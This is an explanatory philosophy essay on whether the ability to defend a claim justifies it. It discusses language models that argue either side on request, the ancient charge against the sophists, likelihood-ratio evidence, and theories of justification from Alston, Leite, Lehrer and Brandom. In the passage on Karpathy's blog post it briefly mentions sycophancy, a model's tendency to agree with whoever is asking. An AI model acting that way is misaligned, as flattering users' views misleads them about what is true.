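# Arguing both sides on demand: whether being able to defend a claim counts as justification for it

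## What it means to defend a claim, and the problem when a model can defend its opposite

Arguing both sides on demand means making a case for a claim or for its denial, whichever someone asks for. Barristers and school debaters do this, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, do it in seconds on almost any subject. The practice bears on an old question in the theory of knowledge, because some philosophers hold that a person is justified in a claim if they can defend it against challenges. An arguer who can defend a claim and its denial about equally well seems to be a problem for that view. Ancient critics had a similar worry about Protagoras, a Greek teacher of argument in the fifth century BC, whom they accused of making the weaker argument the stronger.

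A user might ask a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare. In a separate conversation, another user might ask the same model to argue that the Act weakens it. Each would receive a confident, orderly essay. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* uses nearly this pair of requests to illustrate a test for political bias built by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the full test, which has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. By Anthropic's own measure, most of the six models tested engaged with both requests in a pair to a similar degree.

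The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy encountered the same ability while working on a blog post. In a March post on X, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he had spent four hours using a language model to improve his draft's argument and felt that it was very convincing. Then he asked the model to argue the opposite. He wrote that the reply demolished his argument and "convinces me that the opposite is in fact true". He concluded that models are a real help in forming an opinion, as long as the user asks for arguments in more than one direction and watches for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever is asking. Karpathy gave neither the topic nor the text of the two arguments, so his story shows little beyond how convincing one reader found them.

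### How a prompt sets the side

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, given the user's prompt and the rest of the conversation so far. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of human writing, including briefs, newspaper columns and debate speeches on every side of most public questions. They then train it further to follow instructions. After the prompt "argue that the Act weakens healthcare", a reply that argues for that conclusion is far more probable than one that argues against it, so the user gets an argument for it. The prompt sets the side just as it sets the topic or the length, and a user who replaces "weakens" with "strengthens" gets an essay for the opposite conclusion.

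A company that offers a model to the public can also set the side the model argues. It usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation begins, and Anthropic reports that the wording can make a substantial difference to Claude's political answers. Training also affects how Claude answers. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that each side would recognise as its own. During training, Anthropic also rewards replies that fit certain traits, including a reluctance to volunteer opinions on contested political subjects. Claude's ability to argue both sides is therefore partly something Anthropic aimed for, as is its reserve when a user asks for its own opinion of the Act.

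To argue fluently for a side, one has to know some of what people say for it, put the reasons in order, and anticipate objections. A student assigned a side at random can do all of this by the evening of the debate without believing any of it. A model that writes an essay for each side also doesn't have to keep the two consistent. It may treat a study as decisive in one conversation and as flimsy in the other, and neither user will see the contradiction. The model might still have a settled leaning on healthcare, but an essay written on request is poor evidence of it.

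### Defence, persuasiveness and soundness

A defence of a claim consists of reasons for it and answers to objections. To defend the claim that the Act helped sick people, a speaker would need to give a reason, such as that more people now have insurance, and answer objections, such as the cost of premiums. A defence on demand is one that a speaker gives because someone asked for that side, whatever the speaker would otherwise say. The assigned position is the side the speaker has to argue.

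A claim is defensible for a given speaker, by a given standard, if that speaker can produce a defence that meets the standard. A health economist may be able to defend the claim that the Act weakens healthcare when her neighbour cannot. A defence that would pass in a newspaper column may fail to convince three referees who know the data. So the remark that a model "can defend both sides" is incomplete until someone names the standard. If the standard is low, the ability is unremarkable, because a clever person could say something in favour of most claims.

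A defence is persuasive to the extent that it moves an audience toward its conclusion. It is sound if its premises are true and support that conclusion. An essay that cites an invented study of hospital deaths is unsound, but it may persuade everyone who doesn't look the study up. A sound proof may persuade nobody if its notation is unfamiliar. Karpathy's two arguments both persuaded him, but his post doesn't show whether either was sound.

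Two opposite defences can both be sound if "support" means something weaker than proof. If it meant proof, true premises would guarantee two conclusions that cannot both be true. Reasons about policy mostly give the weaker kind of support. It may be true that the Act brought insurance to people who had none, which counts in its favour, and also true that some buyers pay more than before, which counts against it. The essays may also judge the Act by different criteria, coverage in one and cost in the other, in which case they contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

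### Being justified and justifying

Philosophers of knowledge use "justification" to mean a good standing that a belief can have with respect to truth. This is epistemic justification, and it comes in degrees. A belief can also be appropriate in other ways. Rebus Community's open textbook chapter *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Kim, whose belief comforts her and may also be in her interest. Comfort might give her a psychological justification and self-interest a prudential one, but neither bears on whether her belief is true.

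In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, the American philosopher William Alston (1985) says that to call a belief epistemically justified is to rate it highly relative to the aim of "maximizing truth and minimizing falsity" across a large body of beliefs. The body must be large because otherwise a person could do best by believing only a few obvious truths. Alston also says that adequate evidence must make the belief at least probably true, and that the believer must be justified in accepting the evidence. Suppose someone believes, because of an unsubstantiated rumour, that the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin has told his cabinet he will resign. Such an announcement would be good evidence that Begin will resign, but a person who has only the rumour is not justified in expecting him to. A fluent essay can have the same defect if each step follows from a premise that nobody had any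 reason to accept.

Having good reasons available is also different from believing something because of them. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, describe a person who knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable. That person has justification to believe that Simon is probably home, even before forming any belief about it. Philosophers call this propositional justification, and use "doxastic justification" for a belief that someone holds in a justified way. The distinction matters for essays written on demand, because a reader could get good reasons for a claim from a writer who doesn't believe it.

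The most important distinction for arguing both sides is between being justified, which is a state, and justifying, which is an activity. In Alston's example, he is justified in believing that there is milk on the table because he sees it there, although he has done nothing to show anybody that there is milk or that his belief is in order. Justifying means showing such things. Alston thought that writers on knowledge confused the two amazingly often. He also rejected the weaker view that people are justified only in what they would be *able* to justify if someone asked. He pointed out that most people are quite incapable of justifying their beliefs about what they see or feel, so that requirement would leave them with far fewer justified beliefs than anyone supposes.

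Robert Audi, another American philosopher, drew the same distinction with a comparison that Leite (2004) quotes in *On Justifying and Being Justified*. A little child can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack, and in the same way a person can have a justified belief without being able to show a doubter that it is justified. But according to Graham (2023), in *Does Knowledge Entail Justification?*, Audi also connects being justified with justifying. He thinks that whatever makes a belief justified must be the sort of thing a person could cite in justifying it. On Graham's reading, Audi also requires the believer to be able to cite it, so the beliefs of very young children are neither justified nor unjustified. This seems to conflict slightly with the comparison. Perhaps the two can be reconciled by distinguishing citing a ground ("I can see it") from proving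 to a sceptic that the ground is good enough, which is much harder.

Graham uses dictionaries to show that ordinary English supports two senses of "justified". In the stricter sense, a belief is justified only if the person who holds it can produce the grounds. In the looser sense, a belief is justified if it meets a standard, as a printed page is justified when its lines run flush to the margin, even if the person can't show that it does. Alvin Goldman did not build the stricter sense into his theory. He held that a justified belief gets its status from whatever processes or properties make it justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) described the view that a justification is an argument or defence a person can give, and left open whether a justified believer can give one.

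Leite, by contrast, proposes that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked under appropriate conditions. His motivating case is a man who insists on a surprising claim, offers reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no reply when someone points this out. It would be dogmatic of him to keep believing the claim, and his failure in the conversation seems to be what shows that he is not justified. The case is persuasive, though Alston could answer that a man with only bad reasons was unjustified before anyone questioned him. Leite also describes justifying as a sincere activity, in which people state what they take to be good reasons and commit themselves to believing on that basis. An essay on an assigned position need not involve any such commitment, even when a sincere believer might have written every sentence in it.

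### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Whether a defence on demand is evidence for its conclusion is a separate matter from whether anyone is justified, and it has a fairly exact form. A smoke alarm is useful because it is much more likely to sound when there is a fire than when there is none. Suppose that an alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire and on 1 per cent of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

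likelihood ratio = P(alarm sounds, if there is a fire) ÷ P(alarm sounds, if there is no fire) = 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95

Hearing the alarm should multiply the odds of a fire by this ratio. If fires break out on one evening in a thousand, the odds are 1 to 999 before the alarm and 95 to 999 after it, which is a probability of about 8.7 per cent. A fire is still unlikely because fires are rare, but it is now far more likely than the original 0.1 per cent, so it is sensible to get up and look.

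If the alarm has a fault and sounds every evening whatever happens, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999. The sound then carries no information about fire. An alarm that also goes off whenever someone makes toast falls between these two cases. If it sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire and 19 per cent of evenings without, the ratio is 5, so hearing it is weak evidence that raises the probability of a fire to about 0.5 per cent.

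Philosophers sometimes use a different measure. Alston mentions the option of calling a ground adequate for a belief when the belief is highly probable given that ground. This measure can mislead when used to judge defences on demand. When the faulty alarm is sounding, the probability that there is no fire is 99.9 per cent, but the sound doesn't support that conclusion, because the probability was the same when the alarm was silent. The likelihood ratio separates what the alarm adds from what the householder already had reason to think.

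A model that writes an equally good case for whichever side the user names is like the faulty alarm, in that the fact that it wrote one may have a likelihood ratio of 1. But unlike the alarm, an essay contains statements that a reader can check, such as those about insurance rolls and hospital bills. Once confirmed, those facts may have a much higher likelihood ratio.

### Three questions

The pair of essays on the Affordable Care Act raises three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

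1. Does a defence on demand support its conclusion? This is a question about evidence, and the answer may differ for the existence of the essay, its quality and the facts it contains.
2. Does the ability to argue both sides refute the view that justification is defensibility? If being able to defend a claim were enough, a model that could defend the claim and its denial would seem to be justified in both. Much depends on how demanding the standard for a defence is, and on whether the defender has to mean it.
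3. Does the ability show that the arguer has no reasons of its own? A barrister who could have taken either brief may still think that one of the clients is guilty, and have excellent reasons for thinking so.

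## The ancient charge of making the weaker argument the stronger

Complaints about people who can argue either side are at least as old as the sophists, teachers who toured the Greek cities in the second half of the fifth century BC. They taught many subjects for a fee, and public speaking was central to most of their teaching. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* explains that a man in democratic Athens needed to speak well to succeed in politics and to defend himself in court. Critics complained that the sophists' pupils learned to win whether or not they were in the right.

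### Protagoras' two claims

Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BC) was the most prominent of the sophists. Diogenes Laertius, a biographer writing more than six centuries later, reports that Protagoras was the first to hold that there are two opposed *logoi* on every matter, a Greek word that can mean statements, speeches or arguments. In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle connects Protagoras with making the weaker *logos* the stronger, and adds that people were right to object to this training. Almost nothing Protagoras wrote survives, so it is hard to know how he explained either idea.

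Bonazzi (2023), in *The Turn to Language*, quotes another ancient report, according to which Protagoras said that on every question one can argue "equally well in one direction or the other". This is a much bolder claim than the one in Diogenes, because there can be two opposed arguments on every matter even if one of them is usually terrible. If a speaker can always argue equally well for both sides, a listener who takes a good argument as a sign of truth could be persuaded of either.

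Plato took Protagoras' most famous sentence, that man is the measure of all things, to mean that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) points out that this reading does not fit these claims, because the two *logoi* would not be opposed. Making a weaker argument stronger requires a real disagreement, but if the wind is cold for one person and warm for another, both are right and neither has the weaker argument. The entry therefore suggests a looser reading, on which Protagoras meant that a great many questions have two sides.

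Bonazzi gives an example of how Protagoras may have worked. A pentathlete accidentally killed Epitimus of Pharsalus with a javelin. The Athenian statesman Pericles is supposed to have spent a whole day with Protagoras discussing whether the javelin, the thrower or the umpires were responsible. Bonazzi says a physician would name the javelin as the cause of death, a judge would look at the thrower, and the organiser of the games might look at the umpires. These answers are compatible as long as "responsible" means something different in each, but they compete once a court has to decide whom to punish. The story doesn't include a verdict, and Bonazzi thinks reaching a single answer was not the point of the exercise.

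### The *Clouds* and the trial of Socrates

Aristophanes mocked the sophists' promise in his comedy the *Clouds* (423 BC). The main character, Strepsiades, is an old man with large debts who decides that the easiest way to escape them is to defeat his creditors in court. He enrols at the Thinkery, a school run by Socrates, whom Aristophanes portrays as a sophist. Strepsiades turns out to be a hopeless student, so he persuades his son Pheidippides to go with him to the school. There they meet the Stronger Argument, who stands for a life of justice and self-discipline, and the Weaker Argument, who stands for injustice and self-indulgence. The Weaker Argument wins a popular vote and takes Pheidippides inside for his education.

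The training works, and Pheidippides gets rid of the creditors, but then he beats his father and persuasively justifies it. When he prepares to beat his mother too, Strepsiades leads a mob to attack the Thinkery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that Aristophanes parodied seems to have come from Protagoras. The play is good evidence that Athenians knew the charge by 423 BC, but because it is a comedy, it doesn't reliably show what any sophist taught. The real Socrates did not charge fees and often said that all he knew was his own ignorance.

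Socrates faced the same accusation at his trial in 399 BC. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of his defence speech, he says that people had been spreading it for years before anyone prosecuted him, citing Aristophanes' comedy as an example. *Preliminary Reflections on the Rhetoric of Aristotle’s rhetoric* (2008) counts the ability to make "the weaker speech [appear] the stronger" among the reasons for his trial and execution. The formal charge was impiety, so it is perhaps more accurate to say that this reputation turned the jurors against him. The square brackets mark "appear" as a word that is not in the Greek, and including it in the translation significantly changes the meaning of the accusation.

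### The *Dissoi Logoi* and Carneades' speeches on justice

The *Dissoi Logoi* ("double arguments") is a short anonymous work usually dated to the end of the fifth century BC. It survives because someone copied it at the end of some manuscripts of Sextus Empiricus, a much later sceptic. Much of it argues first that two opposite properties, such as good and bad, are the same, and then that they are different. The author argues that good and bad are the same because disease is bad for the patient and good for the doctor, and later that they are different because doing good to one's parents is not the same as doing them harm.

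Both observations are true. They are consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its article on the sophists, because one concerns what is good and bad for different people, and the other what is good and bad for the same people. A speaker who noticed this could use it against an opponent who demanded a yes or a no. So at least some of the ancient skill in arguing both sides was noticing that a question was ambiguous.

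The most famous ancient example of arguing both sides is much harder to explain this way. In 155 BC, Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to settle a matter arising from Athens's intervention in the city of Oropus. One of them was Carneades (214–129/8 BC), head of the Academy, the school Plato founded. According to the traditional story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he defended justice in a public lecture one day, then rebutted his own arguments and spoke against it the next. According to *Carneades (214–129/8 BCE)*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, he argued in the second lecture that justice is a form of folly.

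The evidence for this is weak. Carneades wrote nothing, and every surviving account of the lectures is much later than the embassy. About a century after it, Cicero gave a character named Philus a speech against justice in his dialogue *De re publica*. Hahm (2009), in *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus*, notes that Philus claims to follow the second of Carneades' speeches. Only part of that book of the dialogue survives, and *The Embassy of 155 B.C* explains that we owe some of what remains to Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century AD. Lactantius attributes all of Philus' speech to Carneades, but the scholar John Glucker has questioned this. To recover Carneades' own arguments, a reader has to allow for the purposes of both Cicero and Lactantius.

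The classicist Jonathan Powell goes further and thinks that Cicero invented the lectures. Goh (2018), in *Scepticism at the Birth of Satire*, accepts that this is possible but finds it plausible that a tradition about Carneades arguing for and against something in Rome began soon after his visit. An older history of Rome, on the website Elpenor, presents the episode as fact. It calls Carneades the master of the sophistical school and says that he found exactly as many reasons for injustice as for justice, all equally cogent. Neither speech survives, so nobody can know whether the reasons were equally cogent.

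Carneades may also have had a respectable purpose. Philosophers in the Academy of his time argued both sides of questions, and several ancient sources say they did so to find the truth. At other times they apparently wanted to show that nobody can know anything and that people should therefore suspend judgement. Later sceptics developed this use of opposed arguments into the idea of equipollence. The Academy's philosophers usually argued only against a theory and left its defence to the people who believed it, so if Carneades did give both lectures, he took on both roles himself.

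### The weak man and the strong man

Aristotle's account is the most useful ancient source because it includes an argument. In a list of fallacies in the second book of the *Rhetoric*, he discusses speakers who confuse what is probable in a particular respect with what is probable without qualification. Some argue that because improbable things do happen, it is probable that some improbable things will happen, and so the improbable is probable. This is a mistake because, in a lottery for example, it may be very probable that somebody will win, but that doesn't make it probable that the man with ticket 4,051 will.

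Aristotle then describes two men on trial for assault. The first is weak and pleads that this made him unlikely to attack anybody. The second is strong, so he pleads instead that he was unlikely to do it because he could be sure everyone would suspect him. Aristotle says the weak man's plea is really probable, while the strong man's only appears so. He attributes this kind of argument to a handbook by Corax, a half-legendary Sicilian teacher of rhetoric, and says it shows what people mean by making the worse argument seem the better.

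The strong man is right that fear of suspicion made him less likely to attack, but this doesn't show that he was as unlikely to attack as a weak man, which is what he wants the jury to conclude. Suppose that in quarrels of a certain kind, 20 out of 100 strong men would attack if nobody were going to suspect them, compared with 2 out of 100 weak men. If fear of suspicion stops a quarter of those 20 strong men, 15 still attack, which is seven and a half times the number of weak men. Fear would have to stop 18 of the 20 to make the strong men as unlikely to attack as the weak ones.

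This seems to be what Aristotle means by a particular probability. The attack is less probable *in so far as* the man expected suspicion, but the jury needs to know how probable it is given everything about him, including his strength. Aristotle says the deception comes from leaving out the qualifying clause. The strong man may also be asking the jury to count his fear of suspicion twice. If jurors know from experience that about 15 in 100 strong men attack in such quarrels, that figure already includes the effect of this fear, and they have no reason to lower it when the defendant brings the fear up.

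Aristotle also notices that every defendant can use one of the two pleas, because he either fits the charge or doesn't, and either way he has a reason why he was unlikely to have done it. So the jury can't judge whether a defendant is guilty from the fact that he has *some* plea of this sort. They can still learn something from the plea's content, as they do from the weak man's.

*Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* (2002) defends the strong man's plea. People think about how their actions will look, so realising that everyone expects you to do something can make you less likely to do it. A man who knows his own strength might be especially careful about using it. The paper argues that Aristotle was therefore wrong to treat the plea like the fallacy about improbable things, which has no such psychological basis. This seems right, since fear of suspicion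 stopped 5 out of 20 strong men in the example above.

But the same paper finds so many limits to the plea that the defendant doesn't gain much from it. The plea only works for people who care what others think of them, and for actions they can choose to avoid. The prosecutor can also reverse it by arguing that a strong man who expects the jury to accept the plea has less to fear from suspicion and is therefore more likely to attack. The defendant can then reply that he would have foreseen this argument too. The paper concludes that arguments of this kind have no predictive value. This may go slightly too far, because fear of suspicion presumably deters some people, but that effect needs separate evidence, which the plea doesn't provide.

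The paper also quotes a version of the case from Plato's *Phaedrus* that shows a different problem, which is that an argument can offer real evidence for a false conclusion. A weak but brave man robs a strong but cowardly man of his cloak. Socrates attributes to Tisias, another early teacher of rhetoric, the advice that neither man should tell the truth in court. The coward should say that he had more than one attacker, and the robber should ask how a little fellow like him could have attacked such a big one. The robber's question appeals to what Aristotle calls genuine probability, since small men rarely attack big ones, but the robber is guilty.

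### "Worse" or "weaker"

W. Roberts's English translation of the *Rhetoric* passage has "making the worse argument seem the better", which makes it sound like an accusation of fraud. *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* reports that the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa objected to this translation in 1991 because the Greek has no word for "seem", and because *hēttō* and *kreittō* are more accurately translated as "weaker" and "stronger" than as "worse" and "better". Without "seem", the phrase describes a real change in the argument, and "weaker" need not mean that there was anything wrong with it. A case can be weak because few people believe it or because nobody has yet argued for it properly.

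Schiappa also suggested, on the basis of the *Clouds*, that Protagoras wanted to help the weak and downtrodden displace the old order. The paper replies that this does not explain how Aristotle, who had a definite kind of argument in mind, misunderstood Protagoras so badly. The objection is fair, but Aristotle was born decades after Protagoras died and was unsympathetic to him.

Making the weaker argument the stronger can be read charitably without any theory about Athenian politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Leon, who is on trial for theft. Several eyewitnesses have identified him, so the case for his innocence is weak. Then the defence shows that Leon, who has a clean record, has an identical twin, Pantaleon, a known thief who was nearby at the time. The case for innocence is now the stronger one, and nobody has tricked the jury. This is true even if Leon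 did steal the goods, because the strength of a case depends on the evidence people have. But according to the encyclopedia, Aristotle's disapproval would be deserved if the advocate knew independently that Leon was guilty.

It is unclear how much Protagoras was promising. According to the encyclopedia, he probably didn't claim that he could win every case, or merely that he could make weak cases a little stronger. Perhaps he claimed that, in suitable circumstances, he could find arguments to make the weaker case the stronger. A good defence lawyer could say the same today, and that service would be useful to someone like Leon if he were innocent.

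### Three different complaints

The ancient critics had at least three complaints. The first was that sophists passed off bad arguments as good ones, as the strong man does when he leaves out the qualification. The second was that the skill served injustice by helping people like Strepsiades escape their debts. The third was that winning an argument doesn't show that the speaker is right, because a trained speaker wins just as often when he is wrong.

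Aristotle answers the complaint about injustice in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* (available in English in the Perseus digital library). He says that people can misuse every good thing except virtue, and that strength, health, wealth and military command can all do great harm when misused. He adds that a person is a sophist because of his moral purpose, not his ability. This is a reasonable defence of teaching people to argue, but it doesn't help a juror decide whether to believe a particular speaker.

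Only the complaint about winning and truth bears directly on evidence. Suppose a sophist's pupils win 70 of every 100 cases in which they are right and 70 of every 100 in which they are wrong. The likelihood ratio of a win is then 1, so a win is no more informative than the faulty smoke alarm. If they instead win only 35 of every 100 cases in which they are wrong, the ratio is 2, so a win doubles the odds that the pupil was right. This would be true even if the pupils were dishonest and used a fallacy in every speech.

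Bad arguments affect the evidence if they help false claims more than true ones. But an advocate can use a fallacy to defend an innocent man, and a dishonest advocate can use true premises and careful reasoning to defend a guilty one. The small robber's advocate could have done this by pointing out that small men rarely attack big ones. How often true claims win is therefore a separate question from how good the arguments are and whom they serve. Plato worried that people who see too many arguments overturned might come to hate argument altogether, and how far they would be justified depends on how often true and false claims win.

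### Aristotle's claim that truth is easier to argue for

Aristotle thought that speakers should learn to argue both sides so that they are less likely to miss the real state of the case and can answer someone who argues unfairly. He didn't think they should actually persuade people of both conclusions, because nobody ought to persuade people to do what is wrong. The ability is supposed to help a speaker find out which side is right before he speaks in public.

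Aristotle then says that the two sides are not equally easy to argue for. In Roberts's translation, things that are true and better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". The translation on Perseus also has "always", but puts "generally speaking" before it. Both versions describe a strong tendency with some exceptions. Aristotle is also making two claims, one about proof and one about persuasion, and one could be true even if the other is false.

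Aristotle's claim about persuasion amounts to a truth advantage, meaning that a persuader succeeds more often when the assigned position is true. He doesn't say how large the advantage is. Suppose two equally good speakers argue opposite sides before a jury, and the speaker with the true side wins 60 per cent of the time. A win then gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in favour of the winner's claim. A juror who initially thought the two sides equally likely to be right should now give that claim a probability of 60 per cent. The win would be evidence for the claim, but the jury would still be wrong in four cases out of ten.

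Aristotle says that the true and the just are naturally superior to their opposites, so when a court makes a bad decision, the advocates on the right side must be to blame. But if every defeat of the truth counts as proof of a bad advocate, no result could count against his claim. Testing it would require judging the advocates' skill separately from whether they won, or having the same advocate argue both sides of many questions whose answers somebody already knows. Researchers have recently done something close to this with language models.

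Even with advocates of equal skill, the true side would need better material. In Leon's case, if he was the thief, the jury heard better evidence for the false conclusion than for the true one, and it would be unfair to blame the prosecutor if there was nothing else to find. Popular beliefs would also have to be roughly right, because Aristotle expects speakers to argue from opinions the audience already accepts. He thinks they usually are, because people have a sufficient natural capacity for the truth and in most cases reach it. That may be plausible for questions about who started a fight, but it is much less so for astronomy or medicine, where a whole city could share the same mistake.

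Finally, the audience would have to notice the better argument and care about it. Aristotle had doubts about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he thought that ordinary audiences could not follow an exact proof, that flattery and irrelevant matters easily distracted them, and that some listeners simply wanted what was good for themselves. Bad laws and bad habits of public speaking made things worse. So he taught speakers to arouse emotions and appear trustworthy as well as to argue, and both sides can use those techniques. The more a jury responds to emotion and apparent trustworthiness, the less reason there is to expect the true side to win more often.

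## Accounts on which justification is the ability to answer challenges

A speaker who only has to satisfy a jury can succeed by flattering it. So philosophers who connect being justified in a belief with answering challenges to it have to decide whose challenges count and what counts as an answer. David Annis, Keith Lehrer, Robert Brandom and Adam Leite differ on these questions. They also disagree about whether the speaker has to be sincere, and about whether he must defeat a rival claim or only stop it from defeating his own.

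### Annis and the relevant objectors

Annis (1978), in *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification*, complained that philosophers had ignored the fact that people are social animals. Most theories of justification at the time were either foundationalist, holding that justified beliefs ultimately rest on beliefs that need no support from others, or coherentist, holding that justified beliefs support one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Annis thought both wrongly considered the believer in isolation.

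Annis gives the example of Jones, who has no medical training and believes that a virus causes polio. When asked about it, Jones says he remembers a newspaper reporting that Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, said so. Annis thinks this answer is good enough in an ordinary conversation, but that we would expect a lot more in an examination for a medical degree. Jones has the same evidence in both cases, but the issue-context changes. This is Annis's term for the question at stake and the setting in which it comes up.

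The issue-context also determines who may challenge a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annis requires a person to be able to meet certain objections that express real doubts, and it matters who has the doubts. In the medical examination, the objector has to be an examiner. A passer-by who suggests without reason that Salk might have been lying presumably doesn't express a real doubt. So Annis requires something like sincerity from the challenger. The speaker must hold the belief, since the theory is about justified belief, but Annis doesn't seem to require that the speaker's answer be his own reason for holding it.

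Jones also doesn't have to refute the rival theory that bacteria cause polio if nobody relevant has a real doubt of that kind. He only has to answer the doubts they do have. This explains why people reasonably demand more of a doctor than of a newspaper reader, but it makes justification depend on how good the objectors are. In 1850, a medical student could have satisfied many examiners that bad air causes cholera. He may well have been justified in believing it, because he had good reason to trust his teachers, but satisfying the examiners was little evidence that the belief was true.

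### Lehrer's game against a sceptic

Lehrer, an American philosopher, explains justification as a game between a claimant and a sceptic. The claimant wins if he can "beat or neutralize" the sceptic's objections, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Powell's. Unlike Annis's examiner, the sceptic needs no special position and doesn't have to believe her own objections. She may suggest, for example, that the claimant is dreaming.

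Suppose a woman claims to see a heron beside a pond, and the sceptic objects that it is a plastic one. She beats this objection if, given everything else she accepts, it is more reasonable for her to accept that she sees a heron than that she sees a plastic one. She may, for example, accept that the bird has just caught a fish. The sceptic might instead say that many people keep plastic herons beside their ponds. This is true and doesn't contradict her claim, but it makes the claim less secure. She can neutralise this objection by agreeing and adding that plastic herons don't catch fish.

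A person therefore beats an objection only if her claim is more reasonable for her to accept than the objection. If it is equally reasonable for the woman to accept that the heron is plastic, she has not beaten the sceptic, even if the sceptic has not beaten her either.

In this first game, the woman's answers depend on what she accepts, which may be wrong. Perhaps she didn't see the bird catch anything and is relying on the owner's word that he keeps no garden ornaments. If he lied, she can still win, so Lehrer adds a second, harder game. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* describe an "ultrasystem", which contains what a person accepts, what she prefers to accept and how she reasons, with the errors removed and the removals recorded. The critic in the second game can use those corrections against her. Without the owner's word, the woman may have no answer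 to the objection about plastic herons.

The second game tests for knowledge. Lehrer (1988) proposes that knowledge is undefeated justification, meaning justification that still holds however we remove or correct errors in what the person accepts. The woman may have been justified in the ordinary sense even though she loses this game.

Lehrer did not always require the claimant to be able to answer challenges herself. In a footnote, Leite quotes Lehrer's 1971 remark that the correct answer to "How do you know?" "need not be anything S would be able to produce". A person might have the materials for a winning reply without being able to give it, just as a chess position can be winning for White even if the beginner playing White can't find the moves. The result depends on what the claimant accepts and how reasonable it is, not on how well she speaks. Sincerity matters only in the sense that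 she has to accept the things she uses in her replies.

### Brandom's default and challenge

According to Robert Brandom (2018), another American philosopher, to claim something is to commit oneself to it and take responsibility for it, and one's entitlement to the commitment is "always potentially at issue". To understand a claim, a listener has to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, describes Brandom's model as based on a game in which players keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements.

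Brandom's game has a default-and-challenge structure, in which people often count as entitled to a claim until someone gives them a reason to defend it. If a man says the shop closes at six, his neighbours can normally take his word for it. But if one of them says she bought milk there at seven yesterday, he has to answer her or withdraw the claim. He might explain that the shop stayed open late for the holiday, or pass responsibility to the shopkeeper who told him the hours.

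The neighbour's challenge is also a claim, so the man can ask what entitles her to it. Anyone may challenge a claim, but they need some entitlement to the challenge, so a child can't remove everyone's entitlements by repeating "How do you know?" after each answer. The man usually only has to answer the challenge. Once he has explained the late opening, his original entitlement is enough, and he doesn't need to produce fresh proof that the shop closes at six.

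Sincerity has a different role here because commitment is public. If the man tells people that the shop closes at six but secretly thinks it closes at eight, he is still responsible for what he said, and they can hold him to it. But not every sentence is a claim in this sense. An actor who says on stage that the shop closes at six hasn't committed himself to anything about the shop.

Brandom also denies that a person has to be able to defend every justified belief. Leite quotes him as saying that "one can be justified without being able to justify". Brandom thought externalists, who hold that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to, were clearly right about this. He belongs with the others because he explains how people gain and lose entitlements by making and answering challenges.

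Schaefer (2016) raises a difficulty with Brandom's account of answering challenges. He argues that the inferential relations at the centre of the account make it impossible to recover a lost entitlement, though people seem to do this all the time. A woman who sees wet streets may infer that it has rained, lose her entitlement to that claim when she hears that a lorry has been washing the streets, and recover it when she learns that the lorry broke down before reaching her street. If Brandom's account rules out such recoveries, that is a serious fault, though Schaefer thinks a modified version could allow them.

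### Leite on answering sincerely

Of the four, Leite most directly defends the view that being justified is being able to justify. He argues against what he calls the Spectatorial Conception, on which the facts that make a belief justified are already there before anyone defends it, and a defence just reports them. The conception includes theories like Alston's, on which the causes of the belief matter, and some coherentist theories. Leite thinks successfully defending a belief is more like achieving checkmate than announcing that one has won.

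Leite's argument concerns the reasons *for which* a person believes something. If someone asks whether you are really willing to base your belief in a suspect's innocence on the word of a convicted felon, you would normally consider whether the felon is reliable, not investigate your own psychology to find out what caused the belief. If you replied that, to the best of your knowledge, the felon's word was your reason, the other person might tell you to make up your mind. Leite concludes that people can make something their reason by sincerely committing themselves to it. A theory that treats their reasons as settled independently of such commitments can't allow for this.

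Rationalisation complicates this conclusion. A man who believes in his brother's innocence out of loyalty may sincerely cite the felon's testimony, although he would have believed it anyway. Leite accepts that the testimony isn't the man's reason, because it doesn't explain his belief. So psychological facts still help determine whether a declaration succeeds, and a defender of the Spectatorial Conception might say that these facts, rather than the declaration, determined the person's reasons all along. Leite answers that rationalisation is a special case, and that when people think rationally, their beliefs are explained by the reasons they commit themselves to.

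The ability Leite requires is less demanding than it sounds. A person can have it even if he can't defend his belief when he is rushed or too tired or stressed, just as a sprinter with a hurt toe may still have the ability to run a fast mile. The person also doesn't have to be articulate. An expert mechanic can defend his diagnosis of a faulty fuel pump by tapping it with a screwdriver and saying "Listen to that". Alston objects that most people can't justify their beliefs about what they see. Leite replies that "I see that it is so" can be an adequate defence when there is no unanswered reason for doubt.

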